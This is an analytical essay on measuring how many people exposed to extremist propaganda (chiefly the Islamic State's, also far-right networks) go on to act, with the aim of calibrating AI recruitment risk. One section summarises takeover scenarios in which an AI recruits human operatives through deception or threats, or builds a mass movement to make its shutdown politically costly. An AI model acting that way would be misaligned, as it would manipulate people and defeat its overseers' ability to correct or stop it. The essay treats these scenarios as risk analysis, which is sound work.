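# Conversion yields from mass exposure in online extremist recruitment, and what they imply for recruitment by AI

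## What a conversion yield measures

A conversion yield is the share of people exposed to a movement's propaganda who go on to act for it. Marketers make a similar calculation when they divide sales by the number of people who saw an advertisement. In research on extremism, the act requires sacrifice and is usually illegal, such as travelling abroad to join an armed group or planning an attack at home.

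Few people exposed to extremist recruitment become willing to act. Kurzman (2021) recounts in *Facing Hostility from most of World's 1.8 bn Muslims* that both al-Qaeda and the Islamic State have complained for years in their own publications that Muslims ignore their calls to fight. But "few" is too vague for an estimate, because with an audience of 100 million, a yield of one in ten thousand produces 10,000 people willing to act, while a yield of one in ten million produces ten.

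### Raw yield and causal yield

The simplest version is the raw yield:

Y = A / E

Here E is the number of people exposed, and A is the number of those people who acted, whatever made them act. An analyst has to define both exposure and action before counting either. Exposure can mean anything from a glimpse of a post in a feed to months of deliberate viewing. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) used a broad definition that includes encounters, online or offline, with people, places or settings that promote extremist violence. Narrowing the definition can make E many times smaller, and so raise Y by the same factor, with no additional recruits.

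The causal yield leaves out the people who would have acted anyway:

C = A/E − A₀/E

A₀ is the number of the same E people who would have acted had they never seen the propaganda. Take some invented figures. Two million people watch a video and 40 of them later act, so the raw yield is 2 per 100,000. If 30 of the 40 would have acted without the video, the causal yield is 10 in two million, or 1 in 200,000. (Strictly, the subtraction gives a net figure. If footage of a killing puts off someone who would otherwise have joined, that person cancels out one recruit.)

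Nobody can observe A₀ directly, and self-selection makes it hard to estimate. People already inclined to a cause seek out its propaganda, so exposure and action would be correlated even if the propaganda persuaded nobody. *Social Media*, the terrorism researcher J.M. Berger's 2015 testimony to the United States Senate, gives an example. Since the start of that year, the authorities had acted against at least 30 Americans for trying to join the Islamic State or to carry out violence it inspired. Among the suspects whose path was clear, about a third appeared to have radicalised on al-Qaeda material before the Islamic State rose, and only later changed allegiance. Those who changed allegiance all count towards the Islamic State's raw yield, but it is much less clear how many belong in its causal yield. Some might have acted for al-Qaeda anyway, while others may have needed a territory to move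 to, which only the Islamic State offered. The other two thirds may also have sought out the material.

Experiments avoid self-selection because the researcher decides who sees what. *Does media exposure influence an individual's risk of radicalization?* (2022) summarises a review of 53 studies, published in *Campbell Systematic Reviews*. The review found that a single exposure to supposedly radicalising content has a very small effect, even on people with aggressive predispositions. This is consistent with a low causal yield but is not enough to estimate it. A trial with a few hundred volunteers would miss an effect on one person in 200,000, and no ethics board would let researchers wait to see whether a participant carried out an attack.

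### The stages between exposure and action

Several stages separate a first exposure to propaganda from an act of violence. A person sees propaganda, seeks out more of it, comes to sympathise, makes contact with someone in the movement, attempts violence, and succeeds or fails. Every published rate compares two groups of people, each drawn from one of these stages or from the wider population. Rates that compare different pairs of groups can look very inconsistent even when they are all correct.

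Many people reach the first stage, exposure. *Who Views Online Extremism?* surveyed 1,034 young Americans and found that a sizable majority had come across material online that maligned people for their race, religion or another group trait. Much of that material falls well short of a call to violence, but if "exposed" means "saw something hateful", E includes most young Americans.

Other estimates do not account for exposure. In *The Missing Martyrs* (2011), quoted in Religioscope's *Sociologists seeks to explain the dearth of extremist Muslim terrorism* (2011), the sociologist Charles Kurzman estimated that global Islamist terrorists had recruited fewer than 1 in 15,000 Muslims over a quarter of a century, and fewer than 1 in 100,000 since the attacks of 11 September 2001. His denominator is every Muslim in the world, including people who never saw any propaganda. The two figures also cover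 different periods. Spread evenly, 1 in 15,000 over 25 years is 1 in 375,000 a year, and 1 in 100,000 over ten years is 1 in a million a year.

In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) estimate from polls that at least 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain see suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam as often or sometimes justified, which projects to about 50,000 adults in each country. They compared these adults with the perhaps hundreds of people who had acted, and concluded that 99 per cent of those with radical ideas never act. The remaining 1 in 100 is a thousand times Kurzman's 1 in 100,000. The populations differ, but most of the gap arises because McCauley and Moskalenko start with people who already approve of the violence.

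They also reject the idea that radicalisation is a staircase everyone climbs in order. Their model has two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid runs from people indifferent to the cause up to those who feel a personal duty to fight, and the action pyramid runs from people who do nothing for it up to terrorists. People can skip levels in either. Many join in for a friend, for status or for revenge, without holding radical ideas first. Because some actors were never sympathisers, dividing all actors by all sympathisers overstates how often sympathy turns into action.

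Opportunity can matter as much as belief. McCauley and Moskalenko cite Humam al-Balawi, who attacked a CIA base in Khost, Afghanistan. He had preached jihad online for months but did nothing until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan. At the last step, from plot to attack, the Global Network on Extremism and Technology's *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* (2022) found the highest completion rate, 60 per cent, among people who had radicalised offline and acted alone. That figure does not measure the power of propaganda, because it covers only people who had already got as far as a plot.

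One widely used kind of figure runs backwards. According to SIUE's *Thinking about Predictors of Radicalization to Violence*, an analysis of a national dataset, the internet played some role in the radicalisation of over 90 per cent of American extremists in the last ten years. That is the share of actors who were exposed, and a yield is the share of the exposed who act. Bayes' rule connects them:

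P(acted | exposed) = P(exposed | acted) × P(acted) / P(exposed)

Suppose that 1 person in 100,000 acts, and that 90 per cent of those who act and 60 per cent of the whole population had been exposed. Only the 90 per cent figure resembles a published one. The raw yield, the share of exposed people who act, is then 0.9 × 0.00001 / 0.6, or 1.5 per 100,000. The same calculation for unexposed people gives 0.25 per 100,000. Even the difference of 1.25 per 100,000 is not a causal yield, because the exposed people partly chose their exposure.

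P(acted) and P(exposed) are base rates. A base rate is how often something occurs in a defined population, before anything is known about the individual. For a long time, terrorism researchers rarely measured base rates. Clemmow and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to measure how common the supposed risk factors are among non-extremists, and they cited a systematic review that found only six studies with a control group. They surveyed 2,108 members of the public and compared them with 125 lone-actor terrorists. The terrorists showed signs of exposure to extremism more often, but no single factor predicted violence.

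### Two online movements

The fullest evidence on yields comes from the Islamic State (ISIS), a jihadist group that seized large parts of Syria and Iraq and declared a caliphate there in 2014. Its online campaign ran from about 2013 to 2017. Berger divided the campaign into propaganda meant to win supporters, propaganda meant to provoke enemies, and recruitment itself, which members and supporters did one person at a time, often in private messages. Berger and Morgan estimated in *The ISIS Twitter census* that supporters used at least 46,000 Twitter accounts between September and December 2014, with an average of about 1,000 followers each. Almost one in five users had chosen English as their main language. Between 500 and 2,000 hyperactive accounts produced much of the activity.

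Twitter then suspended supporters' accounts in large numbers, but many came back, and CTC Sentinel's *Tailored Online Interventions* put the remaining total at about 40,000. The same article says that passive material alone was not enough to win over the typical recruit, who also needed personal contact. Volume still helped, because it let recruiters search far more people for the rare one who would act. Yet Berger, in *How terrorists recruit online (and how to stop it)*, thought that many recruits, perhaps most, first learned of the group from the news media and only then sought it out on social media. Even a perfect count of the group's Twitter audience would therefore miss part of E.

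The online far right is older and more loosely organized. Stormfront, a white-supremacist discussion forum that a former Ku Klux Klan leader founded in the 1990s, gave the movement a meeting place with registered members and a long public record. In the 2010s much of the activity moved to the "chan" boards, such as 4chan and 8chan, where users post anonymously and threads soon vanish. The man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 announced his attack on 8chan. Later the most violent circles gathered on the messaging app Telegram, in a loose network of channels known as Terrorgram. Some participants were very young. One British boy began collecting terrorist material at 13, later led the British cell of a neo-Nazi group, and was convicted in 2021 at 16. Because this scene had no caliphate to travel to, its yield counts mainly domestic attackers, while a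 yield for ISIS also has to include foreign fighters.

### Why analysts of AI risk want the number

In some scenarios, an AI system needs human helpers to take power from humans, because software has no body. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky suggests that AI systems might recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises, and have them rent servers and property that nobody else could easily shut down. He thinks a fairly modest amount of property might be enough. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, doubts that an AI would need a physical presence, since people already do a great deal for others they have never met.

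These scenarios require operatives, people who knowingly break the law or make a personal sacrifice. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an online essay whose author calls it very uncertain, describes another route, in which an AI first builds a mass movement so that shutting the AI down becomes politically painful. That route needs millions of sympathisers but relatively few operatives. Testing it requires the rate at which exposed people become sympathisers, whereas testing Karnofsky's requires the rate at which they act.

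Small shortfalls in recruits can matter. In Kurzman's account of the September 2001 plot, its organiser, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, boasted of dozens of recruits for attacks on both American coasts. Al-Qaeda found only 19 men who were trained and willing to die, and Kurzman says this is why the West Coast attacks never happened.

There is little direct evidence about recruitment by AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that understanding of how AI manipulation works is limited and that ethical concerns make realistic tests difficult. It also put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, up from 200 million a year earlier. E could therefore plausibly be large, but the yield is unknown. Analysts turn to extremist movements because they are among the few documented cases in which strangers recruited people to dangerous action online.

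### Choosing the reference class

A reference class is the set of past cases from which an analyst takes a base rate for a new one, and the choice of class can determine the result. Replying to readers of his book, Kurzman wrote that an average of about 20 Muslim-Americans a year had engaged in terrorist plots, compared with about 200 a year in Western Europe, where the Muslim population is roughly five times larger. The European rate per head was therefore about double the American one. Bernard Haykel, reviewing the book in *The New York Times*, objected that martyrs look scarce only if one concentrates on the United States, because suicide bombers had been plentiful in Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan for a decade. Kurzman answered that those three countries accounted for most of the world's terrorist attacks since 2001, and that deaths from terrorism elsewhere had fallen below their earlier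 level.

Joshua Sinai made a different criticism in *The Washington Times*. He argued that attacks in the West were rare partly because governments spent so heavily on preventing them. Kurzman granted that policing had saved many lives but held that far more plots would have appeared if Muslim communities had not rejected violence. Both men could be right. A yield measured in a heavily policed country reflects that policing, and applying it to a place without such policing changes the reference class.

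The definition should also include how people were contacted. GNET found that people exposed to online propaganda with no known social interaction made up only 2 per cent of cases. This group is the natural comparison for an AI that only broadcasts, but the people ISIS's recruiters talked to one at a time may be a closer match for an AI that holds long private conversations.

### The order of work

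An estimator who wants a usable yield works through seven steps.

1. Count the actors, after fixing which acts qualify, in which countries and over which years.
2. Count the exposed, in a stated sense of exposure and over the same years and countries.
3. Divide, and carry the uncertainty in both counts through to the result.
4. Remove self-selection by estimating A₀, for instance from similar people who never saw the material.
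5. Correct for clusters. Recruits tend to come from a few towns and friendship groups, and ten friends who leave together are closer to one event than to ten.
6. Test the estimate against other records, such as those of a different movement or a different decade.
7. Judge whether the yield transfers to the new case. ISIS at its height had a territory to offer and recruiters who kept in constant touch with their targets, and the estimator has to say which of those conditions the new case shares.

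## Counting the people who acted

Published counts of the people who acted, A in the yield formula, can differ widely, even though joining an army abroad leaves far more traces than watching a video. Figures for Americans in the Syrian war range from about a dozen to about 300, and much of that difference comes from what each count includes.

The lowest figure came from James Comey, then director of the FBI, who said in September 2014 that "about a dozen" Americans were fighting in Syria and Iraq (Military Times, 2015). Five months later Steinbach (2015), testifying to Congress for the FBI, estimated that more than 150 Americans had travelled to Syria to join extremist groups or had tried to. Steinbach's total included people who had died, returned home or never arrived, whereas Comey counted only those fighting at the time.

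A running total like Steinbach's can only grow. By early 2016 officials put the total at about 250, including about 25 dead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Islamic State's Acolytes and the Challenges They Pose* (2016). WCBU (2018) reported an estimate of 300 from a George Washington University study. Dividing the 2018 total by the propaganda's 2014 audience overstates the yield, because some of the 300 acted before or after 2014.

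### Attempts, arrivals and allegiances

*ISIS in the West* (Bergen, Sterman and colleagues, 2016), a study for the think tank New America, traced 94 Americans by name. The authorities arrested 67 before they reached Syria, and the other 27 arrived. A is therefore about three and a half times as large if it counts attempts rather than arrivals.

A yield should usually count attempts as well as arrivals. Someone the FBI stops at the airport has already made the decision the propaganda was meant to produce, so counting only arrivals would measure the effects of propaganda and policing together. Arrivals are the better number for estimating how many usable people a movement gains.

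There is no sharp line between attempting to travel and talking about it, though. In *From Cradle to Grave*, Perliger and Milton (2016) of the Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the US military academy at West Point, compiled 1,175 names, including people who had only expressed a strong desire to travel. The more a count includes people who intended to travel but never arrived, the closer it comes to a count of sympathisers.

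The count also depends on which groups are included. In early 2015, according to the Daily Herald, the staff of a US House committee used public sources to list 18 US citizens or residents who had joined or tried to join the Islamic State, and another 18 who had done the same with other violent Islamist groups. The starting count would therefore be 18 for a study of the Islamic State's own propaganda and 36 for a study of jihadist recruitment in general. Limiting a count to Syria and Iraq can also shrink it. HSToday reports that the George Washington University researchers later found 36 Americans who had gone to fight in other countries, mostly Afghanistan, Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen.

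### Hegghammer's count for 1990 to 2010

The best worked example of the method predates the Islamic State's campaign. Hegghammer's *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2013) examines whether jihadists in North America, Western Europe and Australia more often attacked at home or went abroad to fight. Hegghammer had to build both counts himself, covering 1990 to 2010. He included people who tried but failed. He also treated the whole West as home, so a French jihadist who attacks in Germany counts as a domestic attacker.

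He first counted plots. The standard terrorism databases omit foiled attacks and lack information on the participants, so he merged overviews by other scholars and kept only reasonably well-documented plots in which Islamists intended violence on Western soil. In one American list, 8 of the 22 "terrorist plots" did not meet this criterion because they were cases of people leaving the country to join insurgents. He ended with 106 plots: 68 in Europe, 32 in the United States, five in Australia and one in Canada.

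Hegghammer then counted each plotter once, including only those with a direct operational role. Deciding who qualified took judgement. More than 20 people had some part in the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but the role of most of them remains unclear, and he counted ten. In some thinly reported cases he had to include everyone the police had first arrested. The total came to 401 plotters, of whom at least 107 had earlier fought or trained abroad. That left 294, or roughly 300, who went straight to an attack at home. The 107 are kept separate because adding all 401 plotters to a total of foreign fighters would count them twice.

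Foreign fighters were much harder to count. The 107 veterans included only those who came back to attack. Lists of foreign fighters in the war zones were few and unreliable, and arrest figures depended on how keenly each country prosecuted. So Hegghammer gathered 55 statements that put a number on Western volunteers, mostly from intelligence officials, Islamists, journalists and academics, and chose a deliberately low figure for each region. He allowed 100 for the United States in the 1990s and another 100 in the 2000s, and 200 and 500 for Europe in the same decades. With 25 for Australia and 20 for Canada, the total is 945. The regional figures are round guesses, and Hegghammer wrote that the same 55 statements could justify a total as high as 7,500.

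The entry for the United States in the 1990s shows where an eightfold range comes from. An FBI official spoke of 1,000 to 2,000 American fighters, two academics spoke of hundreds if not thousands, and a journalist named about three dozen. Hegghammer recorded 100. For Europe in the same decade he recorded 200, although one report gave 1,000 to 2,000. Using the top of both high ranges would raise his total from 945 to 4,645 with no new evidence. This uncertainty depends on which sources the analyst believes, so a statistical margin of error cannot capture it, and collecting another 55 statements of the same quality would do little to reduce it.

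Hegghammer could safely use the low end of the range because he was testing whether foreign fighting was more common than domestic attack. The low figure of 945 foreign fighters was already about three times the 300 domestic attackers, and any higher figure would have strengthened his case. When calculating a yield, a low A is cautious if the argument is that propaganda is dangerous, but it favors the conclusion if the argument is that propaganda hardly works. An analyst therefore has to divide both ends of the range by exposure.

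The range also changes what his best-known result means. Dividing the 107 veterans who plotted attacks in the West by 945 foreign fighters gives about one in nine. Hegghammer presented this as a maximum. With 7,500 foreign fighters, the rate is one in 70. (The 107 is itself uncertain, and probably too low, because press reports do not always mention that a plotter once fought abroad.)

He checked the ratio of foreign to domestic fighters against the best-documented part of his data, the United States in the 2000s. Other researchers had identified 82 foreign fighters from there, and he had 42 domestic attackers with no known experience abroad, a ratio of about two to one. This sample is smaller, but it rests on individual cases rather than guesswork, and it also shows more foreign fighters than domestic ones.

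The ratio also fell from about 11 to one in the 1990s to three to one in the 2000s. Hegghammer's explanation is that going abroad became harder while more ideologues endorsed attacks in the West. Anyone who counted only foreign fighters over those 20 years would miss much of the growth in recruitment.

### The Islamic State wave

The Islamic State drew far larger numbers. *From Daesh to 'Diaspora'* (Cook and Vale, 2018), a study for a research centre at King's College London, puts the world total at 37,497 to 41,490 people from 80 countries. It covers April 2013 to June 2018 and uses official figures wherever governments had published any. Western Europe accounted for 5,904. Adding the study's highest figures for the United States (272), Australia (214), Canada (100) and New Zealand (11) gives a Western total of about 6,500.

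For September 2015, Perliger and Milton used an estimate of 4,500 Westerners. Some of the gap between 4,500 and 6,500 reflects later departures and later disclosures by governments. Australia's figure was 70 in the estimates Perliger and Milton used and 214 in Cook and Vale's. The rest may arise because Cook and Vale counted "affiliates", a term that covers men, women, children whose parents took them to Syria or Iraq, and infants born there to foreign parents. Their Western European total includes up to 1,023 women and 1,502 minors.

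Infants born in Raqqa were not recruited by propaganda, so they don't belong in A. Removing all minors reduces the Western European count by a quarter, from 5,904 to about 4,400. This figure is approximate. Some teenagers chose to go and should be counted in A. The subtraction may also remove children who were never in the total, because Cook and Vale could not establish whether every government had included women and minors in its figure for "foreign fighters".

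The count should include most of the women who traveled. Almost all the jihadists in the period Hegghammer studied were men, but one in seven of the 604 Westerners whom Bergen and colleagues identified was a woman. The George Washington University Program on Extremism's *Introduction* to its study of American recruits uses "travelers" instead of "fighters" for this reason. Most jihadist groups kept women out of combat but relied on them for daily operations and management. The Islamic State openly called on women to join, so a count of combatants would omit people the group wanted its propaganda to reach. Some women went under pressure from their husbands, however, and a causal yield should exclude them.

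The American part of that study also provides a check on Cook and Vale's count. According to GW Today's *Jihadists Returning to the U.S. Concern Law Enforcement* (2018), the researchers identified 64 Americans who had reached Syria or Iraq and at least 50 more who had attempted the journey. Cook and Vale meant to exclude people whom the authorities intercepted on the way, but they count 272 Americans, which is about four times the number of identified arrivals and close to the official totals that combine arrivals with attempts. They most likely used an official figure that included attempts.

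The George Washington University Program on Extremism's *Methodology and Statistics* counts US residents, whatever their citizenship. Cook and Vale counted citizens, and they warn that a dual citizen may appear in the figures of two countries. To calculate a yield, the rule for counting people who acted has to match the rule for counting the audience. If E is everyone in Belgium who saw a video, A should include a Moroccan citizen who lived in Antwerp and leave out a Belgian who grew up in Casablanca.

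| Count | Who is in it | Failed attempts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hegghammer | Western jihadists who trained or fought in any war abroad | Included | 1990–2010 | 945 to 7,500 |
| Congressional Research Service, citing US officials | Americans who went to fight in Syria | Included | To early 2016 | About 250 |
| Bergen and colleagues | Named Westerners who left to join the Islamic State or another Sunni jihadist group | Included only in a separate list of Americans | To March 2016 | 604 Westerners; 94 Americans, of whom 27 arrived |
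| Perliger and Milton | Named people who wanted to join any group fighting the Syrian government | Included, along with stated wishes to travel | 2011–2015 | 1,175, of whom 800 were Western |
| George Washington University Program on Extremism | US residents who joined jihadist groups in Syria or Iraq | Counted separately | 2011 to about 2018 | 64 arrived, at least 50 more tried |
| Cook and Vale | Foreign men, women and minors with the Islamic State in Syria or Iraq, including infants born there | Excluded in principle | April 2013 to June 2018 | Up to 41,490 worldwide; 5,904 from Western Europe |

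The two long lists of names, with 604 and 1,175 entries, are uneven samples of the wave. Bergen and colleagues worked from news reports and found 165 Britons but only 63 French, although Cook and Vale's totals are 850 for Britain and 1,910 for France. Perliger and Milton had records for 46 per cent of the estimated Spanish contingent, 11 per cent of the French and none of the Norwegian. Such lists help show who the recruits were, but using them to count recruits or compare countries would mostly measure press coverage.

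The choice of years affects the yield more for this wave than for Hegghammer's. Cook and Vale cite a peak of 2,000 arrivals a month in 2014 and 50 a month in 2016. If the audience had been the same size in both years, the monthly yield at the peak would have been 40 times the yield in 2016. A single average for the whole campaign would not show this drop, which came as the group lost ground and governments tightened their borders.

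### The group's own files

The Islamic State kept personnel records on people who entered its territory, and more than 4,000 of these files, covering 2013 and 2014, later leaked. *The Caliphate's Global Workforce* (Combating Terrorism Center, 2016) analysed them. Each file records a person the group itself processed, so unlike a police estimate or a list drawn from the press, the count does not depend on what a suspect intended or on whether a reporter noticed him.

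The 4,000 files fall well short of a total count. They equal two months of arrivals at the peak rate of 2,000 a month, and only about a tenth of Cook and Vale's worldwide figure. They leave out everyone the police stopped on the way, everyone who joined a rival group and everyone who arrived after 2014. Women may be missing too. Cook and Vale cite a separate logbook of 1,100 women from a guesthouse run by the Islamic State, and note that women began to travel in larger numbers only after the group declared its caliphate in June 2014.

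The leaked files are especially unreliable for counting Westerners. Perliger and Milton say that most of the data concerned fighters from North Africa and the Middle East. Hegghammer had the same difficulty with earlier lists of foreign fighters in Iraq. The Sinjar records, which cover one organisation over 12 months, had six Westerners among 606 recruits. In other lists, which covered only the dead, the arrested or the suicide bombers, the Western share ranged from 0.6 per cent to almost 15 per cent. He also noted that a clerk might record a French Algerian as an Algerian. The leaked files can still provide a minimum for the number of arrivals, but multiplying their Western share by a world total would not give a reliable count of Westerners.

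### Attackers at home and plots that failed

Some people inspired by the Islamic State never left home. The George Washington University study, as summarised in Daily Alert's *Trending Topics*, counted 22 jihadist attacks by "homegrown" extremists in the United States between 2011 and 2017. Of the 12 travellers who had returned, one came back intending to attack, and none succeeded.

The 22 attacks and the 300 Americans who travelled or tried to do not show that travel was about 14 times as common, because the 300 includes failed attempts and the 22 leaves out foiled plots. The 22 also counts attacks, some of which may have had more than one attacker, and it covers jihadists of every allegiance. Since the count stops in 2017, it can be used to estimate a yield for the caliphate years, but not to show whether the Islamic State's propaganda still produced attackers after the group lost its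 territory.

Attack totals from elsewhere need the same care. Cook and Vale cite more than 4,300 attacks by the Islamic State and its sympathisers, but only about 140 took place outside Syria and Iraq, and not all of those were in the West. Estimating the number of people from the number of attacks also requires deciding whom to count. Bergen and colleagues found that ten key perpetrators carried out the Paris attacks of November 2015 with the help of 21 other militants, so the total is ten if it covers only attackers and could be as high as 31 if it covers all operatives.

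Some attackers are already in the count of foreign fighters and should be counted only once in A. Perliger and Milton describe one, Mehdi Nemmouche, a Frenchman who went to Syria, joined the Islamic State, and killed four people at the Jewish Museum in Brussels in May 2014. If E is the French audience for the propaganda, A should include him as a French case, even though he attacked in Belgium.

Foiled plots are the hardest problem in counting domestic attackers. Only 24 of Hegghammer's 106 plots were carried out, and only 12 of those killed anyone. Counting only the attacks carried out would discard more than three quarters of the plots, and the yield would again depend on policing as well as propaganda. Counting all 106 might include people who would never have attacked, since nobody can be sure what the suspects in a foiled plot would have done. Hegghammer also warns that news reports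 tend to favour the police's allegations over a suspect's claim of innocence. He worried less about plots that governments had kept secret, because thwarting an attack is good publicity for the agency responsible.

Informants make this worse, above all in the United States. Hegghammer cites research that found them in more than a third of American terrorism investigations in the 2000s, and in 62 per cent of the prosecutions in the top 50 cases. Mueller and Stewart, whom he also cites, examined 50 American cases and judged that the authorities had essentially created or greatly facilitated 24 of them. Courts had rejected every entrapment defence by the time he wrote, but the legal test is irrelevant to a yield. If an informant supplied the encouragement and the weapon, counting the defendant as a recruit of the propaganda attributes the informant's influence to the propaganda. Reporting the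 count with and without such cases would show how much this matters. For Mueller and Stewart's list, the two counts are 50 and 26.

Blocked travel also shifts people between the two counts. At least 13 of the domestic plotters in Hegghammer's data had first wanted to fight abroad. Several turned to an attack at home when they could not get to a war, and in two American cases FBI informants drew the men into a domestic plot. If a country stops would-be foreign fighters from leaving, its count of domestic attackers may therefore rise while the number of people willing to act stays the same. The two counts should therefore be combined, with each person counted once, before dividing by exposure.

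## Estimating how many people saw the propaganda

The number of people exposed, E, has to be estimated because nobody records everyone who sees a piece of propaganda. Researchers have done this in four ways: counting supporters' accounts, adding up those accounts' followers or video views, surveying the public, and logging what people search for and watch. For the Islamic State, the figures range from 46,000 Twitter accounts to about 78 million American adults. Most of that gap exists because the methods measure different kinds of exposure. An analyst who uses whichever figure is easiest to find can therefore change the yield by a factor of more than a thousand.

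### Supporters' accounts

The figure of at least 46,000 accounts comes from Berger and Morgan. Berger had spent much of 2014 collecting supporters' accounts and had about 4,700 when the project began. From these, the researchers chose 454 "seeds" that had tweeted within the previous four months and followed no more than 500 accounts. They set that limit because people who follow thousands of accounts tend to follow many that have nothing to do with the group. They then collected all 49,379 accounts that the seeds followed. They avoided using the seeds' followers, who included journalists, spies and members of rival groups.

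Many of the 49,379 accounts belonged to people who did not support the Islamic State. The researchers first removed about 3,000 accounts that mainly posted automated content or spam, and every account with more than 50,000 followers, since these large accounts overwhelmingly dealt with other subjects. That left 43,538. They then read a random sample of 1,000 accounts and judged each by its tweets. If the tweets were unclear, they looked at the profile, then at the account's followers, then at the accounts it followed. Of the sample, 65 per cent were clearly supporters, 5 per cent were ambiguous and 30 per cent were not supporters. After coding further samples, the researchers estimated that the full collection contained about 35,000 supporters, and they took 30,000 as a safe minimum.

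The other 16,000 came from the almost 2 million accounts that those in the first collection followed. Twitter's limits on data access made it impractical to examine these in the same way. A machine-learning model estimated that 65,000 to 95,000 of them were supporters, but when the researchers checked some of the accounts it had picked, relatively few were. They suspected the problem lay in the data used to build the model, in which roughly 70 per cent of accounts were supporters, compared with less than 5 per cent of the 2 million. When supporters are this rare, even a small error rate can greatly inflate the count. A model that wrongly flags 2 per cent of non-supporters, for example, would add nearly 40,000 false supporters. The researchers therefore re-sorted the likeliest accounts by how many of their followers belonged to the first collection, and settled on a minimum of 16,000 supporters.

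The study's upper limit is much less certain. It is about 70,000 in the summary and 90,000 in the main text, although the researchers thought the true number was closer to the minimum.

Even 46,000 may overstate the number of people. It includes every account active at some point over about two months, and Twitter was suspending accounts throughout. The researchers guessed that fewer than 1 per cent were duplicates. But 57 per cent of the suspended accounts in their main sample were no more than a few months old, which they took as a sign that the same people kept returning under new names. However, the count leaves out most supporters who hid their views.

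Even if 46,000 were an exact count of supporters, dividing recruits by it would give a rate for people who already sympathise, not for everyone who saw a video. Few of these supporters seem to have been in the West. Of the 20,000 accounts in the main sample, 292 had revealed their location. None of those was in the United States, and no Western country had more than a handful.

### Followers

The 46,000 supporter accounts had an average of 1,004 followers each, or about 46 million follows in total. The number of distinct followers is smaller, because this total counts someone who follows 200 supporters 200 times.

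Berger and Morgan's follower totals count many of the same accounts repeatedly. The 20,000 accounts in their main sample had about 20 million followers in total, counting a follower once for each account it followed. About 44 per cent of that total, or 8.8 million, came from at most 49,379 other accounts in their collection, so each of those was counted about 180 times on average.

The remaining 56 per cent of followers were outside the collection. If the same proportion held for all 46,000 supporters, they had about 26 million outside followers, counting an account once for each supporter it followed. That would be 26 million separate accounts if each outsider followed only one supporter, but only about 145,000 if outsiders followed as many supporters as insiders did. The true number is probably in between, but the published figures are not enough to narrow the range.

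The median account had 177 followers, and 73 per cent had fewer than 500. The mean was much higher because a few accounts held a large share of the slots. The 4 per cent with more than 5,000 followers must have held at least a fifth of them. The total number of slots is the number of accounts times the mean, so the 8 million or so that comes from multiplying by the median is too low. The mean itself may be too high, because it comes from the 20,000 accounts that were most clearly supporters, and the other 26,000 may have had fewer followers.

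The follower total could be higher or lower than E. It includes followers that supporters bought from marketing firms, which were not a real audience. One account gained nearly 100,000 of these almost instantly before Twitter suspended it. Real followers might not have opened the app on the day a video came out. Other people saw the material without following any of the accounts, because supporters tweeted in coordinated bursts that pushed hashtags into Twitter's trending lists and search results.

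### Views and viewers

A view is better evidence of exposure than a follow because it means somebody at least started the video, but one person can produce many views. In *The eGLYPH Web Crawler*, a study by the advocacy group Counter Extremism Project, researchers searched YouTube every 20 minutes from March to June 2018 for copies of 229 known Islamic State videos and clips. They found 1,348 uploads with a combined 163,391 views.

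Videos that appeared more than once made up 91 per cent of those uploads. One video that encouraged attacks in the West drew 405 views before its removal. A second copy drew 113, and at least ten more drew 990 between them. A supporter who watched every copy would account for a dozen of those 1,508 views. Viewers could also include journalists, researchers and YouTube's moderators. A few such viewers would matter most for the 1,026 uploads that stayed online for less than two hours, because these averaged only 14 views each.

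The total also leaves out a lot of viewing, because the Counter Extremism Project checked each upload for only three days, found only uploads that matched its keywords and its set of known videos, and covered a single site. So Islamic State videos got at least 163,391 views in those three months, but the number of viewers could be well below that.

To convert views into viewers, an analyst divides by the average number of views per viewer:

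E = V / v

V is the total number of views, and v is the average number of views per person. Public view counts give V but not v. A platform could estimate v from its own records, but an outside researcher has to take it from a survey.

### Asking the public

Surveys count viewers directly, and the best one on Islamic State videos is in *Who views graphic media and why?* (Redmond, 2017). In the spring of 2015, Redmond asked 3,341 American adults, "Did you watch one (or more) of the ISIS beheading videos?" About 20 per cent said they had watched part of one, and 5 per cent said they had watched all of one. The respondents came from a panel that a research firm had recruited by sampling home addresses, and Redmond weighted their answers to match the adult population.

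The two groups together make up a quarter of adults. Young's *A new study has investigated who watched the ISIS beheading videos, why* (2019) gives the same shares for the 3,294 people in the published version of the study. But UC Irvine's press release, *People who watch beheading videos are motivated by fear of terrorism* (2019), puts the share who watched "at least part" at about one in five, which seems to leave out the 5 per cent who watched to the end.

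In an earlier poll, by HuffPost and YouGov in November 2014, only 9 per cent of 1,000 American adults said they had watched one of the beheadings. The margin of error on that figure is about two points, so chance alone cannot explain the difference between 9 and 25 per cent.

Most of the gap probably comes from the surveys' different answer options. The HuffPost poll separated the 9 per cent who had watched a killing from the 23 per cent who had watched only other parts of the videos. In Redmond's survey, someone who stopped before the killing had watched "part of it". The two HuffPost groups total 32 per cent, slightly more than Redmond's quarter. The 9 per cent is also compatible with the 5 per cent in Redmond's survey who watched the whole video, because a person can see the killing without watching all of it.

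The answers are also less reliable because television news showed edited clips, which many people counted as part of the video. When Redmond asked respondents why they had watched, 37 per cent of those who had started a video and stopped said it was on the news. So did 9 per cent of those who claimed to have watched a whole video, although news programmes did not show one. Removing both groups cuts the share of adults who started and stopped from 20 per cent to about 12.6, and the share who claimed to have watched a whole video from 5 per cent to about 4.5, so roughly 17 per cent of adults may have seen some of an original video. Even this may be too high, because 22 per cent of those who stopped gave no reason for starting, and some of them may also have seen only news clips.

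The two surveys also differed in timing and recruitment. Redmond's respondents had several more months to come across a video, and HuffPost used an opt-in online panel. Embarrassment may have lowered both figures, since half of the HuffPost respondents thought watching was disrespectful to the victims.

The table turns these shares into people, using a population of about 245 million American adults.

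| What counts as exposure | Source | Share of adults | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched a whole beheading video | Redmond | 5% | 12 million |
| Watched a beheading | HuffPost | 9% | 22 million |
| Watched some of a video, leaving out those who cited the news | Calculated from Redmond | About 17% | 42 million |
| Watched some of a video, including news clips | Redmond | 25% | 61 million |
| Watched a beheading or any other part of the videos | HuffPost | 32% | 78 million |

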